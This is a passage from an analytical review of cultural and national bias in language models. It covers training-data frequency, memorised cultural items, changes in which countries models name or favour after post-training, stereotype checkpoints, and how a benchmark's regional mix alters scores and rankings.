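A document with six mentions of Japan and three of other countries scores log₂(6/3), or 1. A document scoring at least 0 counts as evidence if the culture and the item are close enough to fit together in the model's training context, which is 2,048 tokens for OLMo-7B. A document with three mentions of Japan and four of other countries scores −0.42. A document scoring between −1 and 0 counts only if the item appears within two sentences of the culture's name.

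For each culture for which the model produced the item, MEMOED then divides the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention the item. If one culture's share is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, the item counts as memorised for that culture. For items produced for five or fewer cultures, MEMOED picks the culture with the highest share, if that share exceeds 1/110.

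In a group of n numbers, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average. That limit is 2.24 for six numbers and 2.45 for seven, both below the threshold, so a dish that the model produced for six or seven cultures can never count as memorised, whatever the documents contain.

By this test, 46 percent of the different dishes and 26 percent of the garments were memorised. Cultures that appeared in more training documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised garments.

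Memorised items made up only a small part of what the model wrote, though. 98 dishes and 110 garments, such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, appeared for at least half of the cultures. These generic items made up 79 percent of the food responses and 91 percent of the clothing responses, while memorised items made up 4 percent and under 1 percent. Nearly all the generic garments were at least 1,000 times as frequent in the training text as the memorised ones. Li and colleagues conclude that very frequent items crowd out specific ones. The effect varied greatly between cultures, and memorised dishes made up 42 percent of the responses for Mexico but none for Trinidad.

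The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to other cultures, such as kimonos to Koreans. The more documents a culture had on food or clothing, the more often its items appeared in responses about other cultures (correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). Some of these cases aren't errors. MEMOED assigns biryani to India and treats its appearance for Pakistan as borrowed, but biryani is also common in Pakistan. The method can only reflect how the training text describes a dish, and that text may link the dish too strongly to one country.

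This is good evidence that frequency affects what a model writes about a culture once the prompt has named it. It is weaker evidence about which country a model writes about when the prompt doesn't name one. It also comes from one small base model, and the researchers didn't change the training text to see whether the output changed. If the finding carries over to questions, a request for ten questions about Trinidadian food might produce several about chicken and rice.

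### When a common word is a bad sign

If frequency were all that mattered, models would do best on the names that appear most often in their training text. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) supports this up to a point. It measured how predictable sentences such as "I live in Nairobi, Kenya" were to models and compared this with their accuracy on questions about time and place. Llama 3 answered 53.9 percent of questions correctly when both places were familiar by this measure and 29.9 percent when both were very unfamiliar. Familiarity explained accuracy better than whether a place was Western did.

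The relationship does not hold for very common words in Arabic. For *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) collected 58,086 names of Arab and Western people, places, dishes and other things, in Arabic and English. They put each name into the same natural contexts and asked models to pick it out.

| Accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B | Arab names | Western names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
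| Places, in Arabic | 80.7% | 95.6% | 14.9 |
| Places, in English | 98.6% | 99.9% | 1.3 |
| Women's names, in Arabic | 63.4% | 77.4% | 14.0 |
| Women's names, in English | 99.9% | 99.1% | −0.7 |

The gap was also large for sports clubs in Arabic, but it was under one point for food, men's names and religious sites. Llama did better on Arab authors and drinks than on Western ones.

The researchers then counted how often each name occurs in a public collection of web text, since the models' own training text is mostly secret. Accuracy was generally best for names with about 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. It was lower for many names with fewer than ten, as expected if the training data explains the bias, but it also dropped for names with more than a million, especially in Arabic.

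Many of those very common names are also ordinary words. The Arabic name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", while the Arabic spelling of "lasagna" has no other meaning. Even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70 percent accuracy on frequent Arab place names that double as ordinary words, while most models reached nearly 90 percent on frequent ones that don't. Most of this gap disappears in English, where the names lose their double meaning.

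Other languages written in Arabic script cause similar confusion. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks like the Persian word for "weight". Models did worst on place names stored as a single token, particularly those with a second meaning, perhaps because the place name and the ordinary word share that token.

These results show that raw word counts are a poor measure of what a model has learned, and that a gap which looks like a preference for the West can come partly from spelling. A search for "makloube" in Arabic also counts every sentence in which something is flipped, so it overstates how often the dish appears in the training text. The results therefore don't show that training on more text about a place makes a model worse at recognising it.

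Naous and Xu also tested preference more directly, by measuring how often a model gave a Western name a higher probability than an Arab one in sentences that suit only the Arab name. Models did this less often in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases, though they still had difficulty with food and drink in both languages.

### More text in a language, more countries named

In CROQ, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared each language's share of an October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot with the number of different places that models named in that language. Across 24 languages, the rank correlation was 0.843. For individual models, it ranged from 0.63 for Command-R to 0.81 for Qwen. The ordinary correlation was only 0.50, partly because English makes up 45 percent of the text and French 4.5 percent, yet models named only slightly more places in English than in French.

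A correlation like this can't show that more text causes wider coverage, because languages with a lot of text differ from the rest in other ways. They tend to have more speakers (the rank correlation between speakers and text is 0.64 in this sample). Some are official in many countries, which adds places to the count directly. Models also write them better. With only 24 languages, there are few cases in which one of these differences appears without the others, but some pairs of languages are informative.

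| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Places named | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 9 | 0.174% | 121 | 1.5% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.193% | 56 | 16.2% |
| Galician | 2.4 | 0.028% | 113 | 0.8% |
| Basque | 0.8 | 0.031% | 68 | 8.6% |

Models named more than twice as many places in Catalan as in Hindi, although the two languages have almost the same share of web text and Catalan has far fewer speakers. The number of speakers is a weak explanation, and its rank correlation with the number of places named is only 0.44. The models' ability in each language looks like a more promising explanation. Galician is close to Portuguese and Spanish, so a model can probably use what it learned from them, whereas Basque has no living relatives. The unusable answers also suggest that ability matters, although the judge model may have marked some of them unusable by mistake.

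*NaijaFacts* (2026) used a better design, which varied the country and the language one at a time. It tested models on questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in English and four Nigerian languages. In English, accuracy was about 50 percent for both the UK and the US and 30 points lower for Nigeria. Accuracy on Nigeria fell another 9 points, to 11.2 percent, when the questions were in Yorùbá, so the country and the language both matter. Models did about equally well on the UK and the US, even though English web text contains much more about the US. Perhaps extra text stops helping once the training data covers a country well. These results measure accuracy, however, and a model can be equally accurate about two countries and still name one far more often.

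The most direct test would change the training text. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) trained a small English model further on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese, which improved its results in Portuguese more than further training in English did. They didn't examine which places the model named before and after, but asking both versions CROQ's questions would show whether the Portuguese text changed them.

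### Why frequency does not predict Japan

In languages other than its own, Japan averaged 577 mentions per language, compared with 92 for Germany and 33 for Russia. The amount of text in each country's language can't alone explain this gap, because Japanese makes up 5.2 percent of the Common Crawl snapshot, slightly less than Russian (6.1 percent) or German (6.0 percent).

What the text is about doesn't explain the bias either. English cultural text is about the United States at least five times as often as about Japan, but in English the models named Japan 1.4 times as often as the United States. Base models came closer to the text, naming the United States twice as often as Japan, and the two countries were named equally often only after post-training. But even the base models named Japan as often as India, which is the subject of at least 2.4 times as much English cultural text as Japan.

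Distinctive customs do not seem to explain the rest of the bias, although a model may choose a country for which it has learned many specific examples. In Li and colleagues' results, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria were all among the five cultures with the most memorised dishes, but Morocco and Nigeria are not among the countries that models name most often in CROQ.

The data explanation is more plausible if the bias depends on how often a country appears in text about a particular topic. A model asked about traditional crafts draws on what usually follows such words, and Japan could be rare in web text overall but common in articles about crafts, etiquette or festivals. This would fit the results in CROQ, where Japan ranks lower on politics and history. Nobody seems to have counted how often each country appears in training text on CROQ's 66 subtopics. This could be done with OLMo's training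 text, which is public, and CROQ already includes answers from later OLMo models.

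## What changes between pretraining and post-training

The geography of training text doesn't explain why Japan catches up with the United States only after post-training. To find out when such preferences appear, researchers compare versions of the same model saved at different stages. Some of these studies trace bias to post-training and others to pretraining, but much of the conflict arises because they measured different things. All of them examined a model's answers or the probabilities it gives to ready-made sentences and options, and none examined questions that a model wrote.

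### Country choices before and after post-training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked the base and post-trained versions of eight models CROQ's 1,320 English questions. The table shows how often each version named three countries.

| Model | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 85 → 25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 | 116 → 35 |
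| Gemma-2-9B | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 | 80 → 18 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 | 71 → 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 73 → 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 | 32 → 310 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 | 35 → 140 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 | 67 → 192 |

After post-training, mentions of Japan rose in all eight models. Mentions of the United States fell in four of them, although the paper describes a sharp rise. The average number of American mentions rose from 299 to 343 because the post-trained versions gave usable answers to more questions (1,307 on average, up from 1,077 for the base versions). Per 100 usable answers, mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26, while mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26. Most other countries were mentioned less often, including Russia, which fell from 26 mentions per model to 3.

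After post-training, all five American and French models named China less often, while all three Chinese Qwen models named it more often. The smallest Qwen model named it almost ten times as often as before. This is the clearest sign in CROQ that a maker's country can affect coverage, but the French Mistral named France less often after post-training, 18 times compared with 41 before. Even the Qwen model that named China most often named Japan slightly more.

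Normalized entropy fell in seven of the eight models and rose in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.70 to 0.71. The number of places named rose in six models. Without the normalization, six models became more concentrated and both Gemma models became more spread out.

The OLMo developers also publish the version of their models made after supervised fine-tuning, so the researchers could separate the effect of that step from the effects of later ones. Each cell below gives the values for the base version, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the final version.

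| Model | Japan | United States | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 64 → 130 → 163 | 97 → 520 → 566 | 0.84 → 0.63 → 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 61 → 361 → 221 | 216 → 390 → 368 | 0.77 → 0.65 → 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 35 → 395 → 478 | 186 → 212 → 171 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 35 → 453 → 386 | 186 → 213 → 289 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.68 |

Supervised fine-tuning changed the totals much more than the later steps did. It made the United States by far the most common answer in the smaller OLMo 2 model and Japan the most common in both OLMo 3 models. The 32B model's answers regained some variety in the later steps. Its final version named 161 places, compared with 88 for the base version, and had slightly higher unnormalized entropy.

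A difference in the prompts could have produced some of this change. Two of the solved examples in the base versions' prompt began with "I'll choose" and a country, while the post-trained versions saw no examples. The researchers therefore gave the base versions' prompt to three post-trained OLMo models. The counts changed, more in the 7B models than in the 32B one, but they remained high for the United States and Japan. The prompt evidently affects the size of the change but doesn't fully explain it.

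### Which country acted more justifiably

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and post-trained versions of models on a political task. They wrote 79 short descriptions of conflicts between two unnamed countries, then filled in the names from a list of eight. In one conflict, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The model has to say whether country A or country B acted more justifiably.

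The researchers didn't wait for the model to write a letter. They read the probabilities it gave to each letter and calculated the log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)). Many models like one letter better than the other whatever the question, so every conflict ran twice, with the order of the countries reversed:

score for China = ½ × [ln(P(A)/P(B)) with China as A + ln(P(B)/P(A)) with China as B]

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 when China is A and 0.6 when China is B. The log-odds for China are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. The score is their average, 0.49, or odds of about 1.6 to 1 in China's favour. A model that gave A 0.8 both times would get 1.39 and −1.39, which average to zero.

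The models were also asked which country acted *less* justifiably in each conflict. A model that favours China should pick China for one question and its opponent for the other. If it picks China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. Bladon and Bent kept the 31 conflicts in which the sign flipped between the two questions for at least 70 percent of model-language combinations. This filter tends to select conflicts in which the models have visible preferences, since a model without any would flip only by chance. But it isn't designed to select for a particular country or stage of training, and a looser version that kept 75 conflicts left the directions unchanged.

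The models came from seven companies. Those from all three Western companies (Mistral, Meta with Llama 3, and Google with Gemma 4) moved away from China after post-training, by 0.72 to 2.04. The Chinese models differed.

| Model | Maker | Base | Post-trained | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
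| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's shift of 3.06 multiplies the odds by about 21 (e^3.06). The paper's abstract gives 18, which is the final odds (e^2.91), not the change. CROQ tested the same Qwen model on a different task and found a jump in mentions of China, so the conflicts alone probably didn't produce the result.

Qwen also favoured China about as much in disputes over airspace, trade or humanitarian crises as in politically sensitive ones (3.09 versus 3.10). It favoured China far more against Japan or the United States than against Indonesia. When the countries were invented, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong over the English-sounding Bretherland, while Mistral favoured Bretherland. Memorised events can't explain preferences between countries that don't exist. On the question of which side was more justifiable, asking Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible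 cut its score from 3.09 to 1.37.

### How far the seven models can be trusted

Bladon and Bent report that six of the seven models moved in the maker's direction. If the directions were random, six or more would do so with probability 8/128, which gives p = 0.125 for a two-sided test. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but with only seven models, neither result is strong.

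"The maker's direction" also overstates the pattern. Western companies' models shifted away from China, but not necessarily towards their maker's country. Mistral, the only French model, scored −1.46 on France when the prompts were in English and +0.45 when they were in French. In English it gave only 9 percent of its probability to either letter, and its base version gave almost none, so these scores describe a small part of what the model might have said.

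There may be a simpler reason for the Western shifts. Post-training often makes a model more decisive, so options it already preferred become much more probable. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found this in two families, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, when it asked models to estimate people's views. The post-trained versions' estimates varied far less from run to run, in one case by a factor of 16, but were further off on average. All six base models with usable results (GLM's is doubtful, as explained below) already leaned slightly away from China, so greater decisiveness alone would push them further in that direction. That would account for all three Western models and for Yi, which had seemed an exception. It can't account for Qwen or Baichuan, whose log-odds went from negative to positive. If greater decisiveness means raising the probabilities to the same power k, it multiplies the log-odds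 by k, and multiplying by a positive number can't change their sign.

This reading is a guess, but if it's right, the only evidence of a maker's influence comes from the Chinese models, and of those only Qwen clearly favoured China at the end. GLM's base version behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already seen example answers. Baichuan's final score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

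The size of Qwen's preference also depends on the format. When the researchers let the model write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, its score dropped from 2.91 to 0.84, or from odds of 18 to 1 to odds of 2.3 to 1. Its actual choices then barely favoured China, because it tended to choose whichever country was option B. In one conflict, it wrote that China's action was more justified, but it preferred Indonesia's when the order was reversed. The models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and leading assistants may behave differently.

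The most serious doubt is whether the base models' near-zero scores mean that they have no preference or that a multiple-choice question fails to reveal one. Bladon and Bent argue that the question does work for Qwen, since the post-trained version shows a strong preference. But that only shows that the question works after post-training. A base model may put nearly all its probability on A and B, as Qwen's did, and still make little use of the story in choosing between them. It is safer to conclude only that this preference becomes measurable in post-training.

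Switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved all seven base models towards China, by 0.06 to 0.81, and the post-trained versions didn't reliably shift more. At least part of the language effect therefore seems to exist before post-training. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the translations, so some of the shift could reflect its choice of words.

### Stereotypes that appear early

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from more than 780 checkpoints (saved versions) of various models. They tested the models on sentence pairs, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. For OLMo 2 1B, most of the rise in this score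 came in the first 130,000 steps, about 7 percent of pretraining.

| OLMo 2 1B | All stereotypes | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| After 130,000 steps | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| End of pretraining | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Final version | 0.60 | 0.58 |

A score of 0.5 should mean no preference, yet the untrained model scored 0.38 on nationality. An untrained model can't favour foreigners, so that figure must come from the sentences themselves, for instance from the spelling or length of certain words. Changes in the score are therefore easier to interpret than its level. Scores were generally stable after pretraining. The nationality score rose, but only by ten of 216 pairs, which is within the range of chance.

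The researchers also counted how often the words in each pair appear near each other in samples of the training text. The model tended to show stronger preferences for stereotypes that had more support in the text. This link appeared within the first few thousand training steps and persisted through post-training. The pattern developed similarly across ten training runs with different random seeds and across models trained on 25 different mixtures of text, although individual kinds of stereotype varied more.

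Yahia and colleagues tested whether post-training changes how a model represents a stereotype. They disrupted the words naming the group, then restored the model's internal signals at a single point each time. Signals from the base version worked nearly as well in the post-trained version as its own did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training seems to leave these stereotyped associations largely in place.

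In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) also found a larger role for pretraining, in 32 cognitive biases such as the framing effect, where a treatment sounds better with a "90% survival rate" than with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned each of two base models separately on its own example answers and on the other's. The results grouped more by base model than by example answers, but both groupings were loose, scoring 0.10 and 0.03 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. These biases also have no direct connection with countries.

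### Whether the studies disagree

Both conclusions can hold at once, as the OLMo 2 models show. In CROQ, supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo-2-7B's mentions of the United States from 97 to 520. Yahia and colleagues tested checkpoints of the same model, along with the 1B and 13B versions, and found that overall stereotype scores stayed fairly stable after pretraining. The training was the same, so the results must differ because the tests measure different things.

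A sentence-pair test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two statements that someone else wrote. Suppose a base model assigns "lazy" three times the probability of "diligent" in a sentence about Italy, and post-training trains it never to comment on the character of Italians. Both sentences become much less probable, but the score doesn't change if "lazy" stays three times as probable. CROQ measures which country the model names when it could name any. A model can start naming Japan twice as often even if its associations with Japan and Malawi don't change.

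That distinction doesn't explain the results of Bladon and Bent, who also compared probabilities. But their prompts asked for a judgement, and post-training consists largely of practice in responding to requests. It may have less effect on sentences that aren't responses to a request. Chat formatting can't be the whole reason, since the post-trained OLMo models still favoured Japan and the United States when given the base versions' plain prompt.

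Yahia and colleagues' results on BBQ, a well-known multiple-choice test, add to the doubt about base models. OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly preferred particular letters, both during and after pretraining, and the models' BBQ bias scores were near zero even though the sentence pairs showed stereotypes. Reversing the options, as Bladon and Bent did, corrects for a preference for a letter, but it can't detect a preference for a country in a model that answers without using the story.

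The studies suggest that pretraining supplies the associations and post-training changes which of them affect the model's behaviour. Qwen's preference for Zhaodong fits this account. The model presumably learned in pretraining that the name sounds Chinese, but this counted in the country's favour only after post-training. Giving all three tasks (the open questions, the conflicts and the sentence pairs) to every stage of one model would make this account easier to test.

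### Example answers and the people who grade them

The OLMo results suggest that example answers are a cause, and Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) directly tested how such answers affect a model's values in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and Alpaca contains model-written tasks with answers. At regular intervals during training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed support, opposition or neutrality toward the topic.

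The choice of dataset mattered a great deal. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. WildChat also made models more neutral on the other topics, which the researchers attribute to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse to take sides.

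Training on graders' preferences usually changed the model's values less. In the standard dataset, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, so they provided little signal for shifting the model's stances. But with one training method, support on climate change rose by 27 points. Preference training could also reshape the model's stances when the dataset was built so that the two answers clearly differed in values.

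These results concern opinions rather than countries. Frequent mentions of Japan in the example answers would be an obvious explanation for CROQ's results, but this remains a conjecture until someone counts how often each country appears in them. That count is possible for OLMo, whose example answers are public.

An older explanation is that the bias comes from the people who write or grade the answers. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that OpenAI had aligned an early model with the preferences of mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. They compared four assistants built on Llama 2 and Mistral with earlier stages of the same models, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Post-training moved all four closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan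 and Nigeria, but made no clear difference relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany and Australia.

After post-training, the models also understood American English better than other varieties. In one test, a model read a conversation from a guessing game and had to name the secret word. Before post-training, the models did about equally well with American, Nigerian and Indian speakers. Supervised fine-tuning then improved one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians.

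Human graders can't be the only cause of the American shift, because three of the four assistants learned from GPT-4's ratings instead. A grader's bias also doesn't always reach the model. Ryan and colleagues examined the scoring model used to train Starling, one of the four. It gave higher scores to answers from an assistant that claimed to come from an English-speaking Western country, and on Reddit questions about countries, it rated 99.4 percent of other countries below the United States. Starling itself didn't seem to pick up this bias. Nobody has explained why graders from the United States or Southeast Asia would make models talk about Japan.

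### Decisive models and the rise of Japan

Greater decisiveness might explain why Japan gained on the United States after post-training, without any new preference. The base models named the United States twice as often as Japan overall, but a model chooses separately for each question. A more decisive model could therefore name Japan more often on questions where Japan was already the most likely answer, so the overall lead of the United States need not widen.

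Suppose half the questions are about crafts and half about the economy. On crafts, a base model gives Japan a probability of 30 percent and the United States 25 percent. On the economy, it gives Japan 0 percent and the United States 35 percent. Averaged over all the questions, the United States gets 30 percent and Japan 15 percent. If post-training makes the model always give its most probable answer, it will answer Japan to every question about crafts and the United States to every question about the economy, so each country will get 50 percent. CROQ's averages changed in much the same way.

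Models becoming more decisive in post-training would also fit how Japan's rank varies by topic. If this is the explanation, Japan should already be the most probable answer to many questions in the base models, which researchers could check by asking each question a hundred times. But it can't be the only change, because a model that only became more decisive would name fewer places, but the post-trained versions named 149 on average, up from 116.

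### Chinese content rules

China's requirement that models reflect socialist values may explain Qwen's preference for China. A company could comply by writing example answers that follow official positions, or by having graders mark down answers that don't. Qwen's scores by type of conflict lend this some support. Its preference for China was strongest in disputes over sovereignty (+4.95) and weakest in disputes over technology exports (+0.54). Guey and colleagues similarly found Chinese models neutral on chip restrictions.

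Government rules on political content explain other results less well. The politically sensitive conflicts produced no stronger preference than the rest, and such rules wouldn't obviously affect whom a model blames for an airspace incident with Canada. Models from the four Chinese companies also ended up with very different preferences, although the same government regulates all four. The companies may have complied in different ways, or aimed their models at different customers.

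Bladon and Bent can't say whether Alibaba intended the preference or produced it as a side effect of training for something else, such as politeness or caution. They also can't tell which step of post-training caused it, because the companies don't publish enough detail. Content rules are a plausible cause of Qwen's shift, but nobody has traced the shift to them. The study also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where the rules would probably have the most visible effect.

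### Learning from other models' answers

In Haslett and colleagues' survey, Chinese models' moral judgements were nearly as close to those of Americans as American models' judgements were. Content rules can't explain this. If Chinese companies fine-tuned their models on answers from American ones, the models might have picked up American values along with the style.

Parts of this explanation are well supported. The practice was common among open Western models by 2024. Tülu 2, an open assistant in Ryan and colleagues' study, was trained on example answers that included conversations shared by ChatGPT users and answers from GPT-4. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on WildChat made both Llama and the Chinese Qwen base models more neutral, which shows that values can spread this way.

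Fine-tuning models on the same examples can also make them more alike in other ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations. When judging answers, both models favored their own less than the developers' post-trained versions did. Some preference remained, and the researchers suspect it comes from pretraining.

We lack evidence that the Chinese models in Haslett and colleagues' study learned from American models' answers, and of how much they did. Without it, this explanation is a conjecture, and there is at least one serious alternative, that Chinese and American models learned similar values from overlapping web text. Copying also does little to explain why the eight assistants in CROQ named Japan so often, since GPT-4o-mini, the only OpenAI model among them, named it least often. An older OpenAI model may have behaved differently,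 but a habit copied from OpenAI would more likely favour the United States.

Testing base versions of the Chinese models could help decide between the two explanations. If Qwen's base version already gives answers closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's, web text is the more likely source. If the resemblance appears only after supervised fine-tuning, the example answers are more likely. The test would need a better format than a single multiple-choice question, for the same reasons that Bladon and Bent's base scores are hard to interpret.

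## How the regional mix of a test changes scores and rankings

The regional mix of a test can decide which of two models scores higher, even if every question is correct. To get the total score, one multiplies the accuracy for each region by the region's share of the questions and adds up the results:

total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here w₁ to wₙ are the regions' shares, which add up to 1, and a₁ to aₙ are the model's accuracies.

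Suppose model A correctly answers 90 percent of questions about North America and 50 percent of questions about everywhere else. Model B answers 80 percent of the North American questions correctly and 70 percent of the rest.

| Share of questions about North America | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 81.2 | 77.8 |
| 67% (two thirds) | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| 50% | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| 5% | 52.0 | 70.5 |

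Both models are the same in every row, but A goes from leading by 3.4 points to trailing by 18.5. The last row roughly matches North America's share of the world's population, but which row is fairest depends on the standard used.

A leads by 10 points in North America and B leads by 20 elsewhere, so they tie when the test has two North American questions for every one from elsewhere, or two thirds of the total. The mix can reverse the order only if each model is better in one of the regions. If A were better in both, it would win whatever the mix, though the size of its lead would vary.

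People wrote the questions in all four real tests below. The tests show how a skewed regional mix changes scores, whoever wrote the questions, but not how skewed a test written by a model would be.

### A test that is 78 percent American

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) contains 9,045 questions that each need a list as an answer, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a certain choreography award. Its 44 annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables on popular topics, mainly sport, entertainment, politics and films. The test covers more than 60 countries, but the questions are unevenly distributed among them.

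| Subject of the questions | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,049 | 77.9% |
| Fifteen other countries, with 119 or 120 each | 1,796 | 19.9% |
| All other countries | 200 | 2.2% |

The published counts include no questions about Canada or Mexico, so "North America" here means the United States. Egypt and South Africa account for 240 of the 285 questions about Africa, and Nigeria accounts for three.

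With this mix, a developer has little to gain from improving a model's knowledge of Africa. A model that scored 30 points higher on the African questions would raise its total score by less than one point. It could gain as much by scoring 1.2 points higher on the American questions.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models, which generally did best on questions about the Americas and Europe and worst on questions about Africa and Asia. A more even mix of regions would therefore probably lower most scores. It might not change the ranking much, because the models are weak on the same regions. The questions are all in English, while many facts about non-English-speaking countries appear mainly in local languages, so the regional gaps partly reflect the language of the test.

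### American questions in 42 languages

A translated test keeps the subject matter of the original. MMLU, a widely used set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, includes questions on American history and law. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages, so a model tested in Swahili may be asked who votes in American elections.

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators marked whether answering each question correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. The majority vote was yes for 28 percent of the questions.

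Western culture received 86.5 percent of the culture labels and African culture 1.1 percent. The paper at one point describes all of these questions as requiring knowledge of Western cultures, which slightly overstates the result. About three quarters of the Western questions that concerned a single country were about the United States. North America received 64.5 percent of the region labels and Europe 20.4 percent.

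The researchers then ranked 14 models on the full sample, on the culture-dependent questions, and on the rest. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all since replaced by much stronger ones. The table compares the two subsets. Changes in rank are measured against the full sample and averaged over the languages.

| | Culture-dependent questions | Other questions |
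|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 792 | 2,058 |
| Models that changed rank | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Places moved, all models together | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Share from science and mathematics | 2.9% | 45.0% |
| Share from the humanities | 55.8% | 10.1% |

In the version published in 2025, Singh and colleagues report an "average shift of 7.3 positions". The results for individual languages show that this figure is the total for all 14 models, so each model moved about half a place on average rather than seven. Most of the moves were by one place, and the largest was by five.

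Even the difference between the two subsets may not come from culture. The questions that don't depend on culture make up 72 percent of the full sample, so model rankings on them were bound to resemble those on the full sample. The culture-dependent set is also less than half as large, so chance affects its rankings more. Singh and colleagues report that rankings were still less stable on culture-dependent questions in a smaller version of the test, which has 200 questions of each kind. But in their table, the German and Yoruba results show models moving more places on the other questions.

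The mix of subjects also makes the results harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, fell three places on the culture-dependent questions in French, German and Spanish. It may know less about the West, or it may be better at mathematics than at philosophy. The larger open models scored higher on the culture-dependent questions (66.8 percent) than on the others (61.6 percent), probably because models do better in the humanities than in science and medicine.

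The audit clearly shows that a standard exam leans towards the United States, but it is much weaker evidence that this lean changes which model ranks first.

### Whose models the questions favour

Changing the regional mix of a test matters most when models from different countries are strong on different regions. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, looked for this pattern by testing 30 open models on 8,640 French questions from a public quiz site. They used another model to label the continent each question was about. Two people checked the labels on 100 questions and found 92 percent of them correct.

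Mosolova and Seddah report that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters did best on questions about their makers' continent. The table averages the published scores for these models.

| Makers' region | Models | Questions about Europe | Questions about North America | Questions about Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 11 | 50.0% | 54.1% | 53.6% |
| North America | 5 | 47.8% | 56.0% | 53.6% |
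| Asia | 3 | 42.0% | 49.7% | 46.7% |

The averages support the claim for Europe and North America but not for Asia, where the Asian models came last. The European models led by 2.2 points on questions about Europe, and the North American models led by 1.9 points on questions about North America. If a test covered only those two continents, the European models would win if fewer than about 54 percent of the questions were about North America.

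However, this European lead depends on including OLMo-3-7B, an American model trained mainly on English, which scored only 33 percent on European questions. Without it, the North American average on European questions rises to 51.5 percent, above the European models' average. Among all 30 models, the North American ones were also slightly ahead on these questions, by 53 to 52 percent.

Comparing each model's own scores across regions is more reliable, because it removes differences in general ability. All five of the smaller North American models scored lower on European questions than on North American ones, by 6 to 10 points and 8 on average. The European models scored only 4 points lower on average, and two of them, Gaperon-8B and Lucie-7B, both built with a focus on French, scored slightly higher on European questions. Replacing North American questions with European ones would therefore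 help the European models by about four points relative to the North American models. Leaving out OLMo makes this figure slightly larger.

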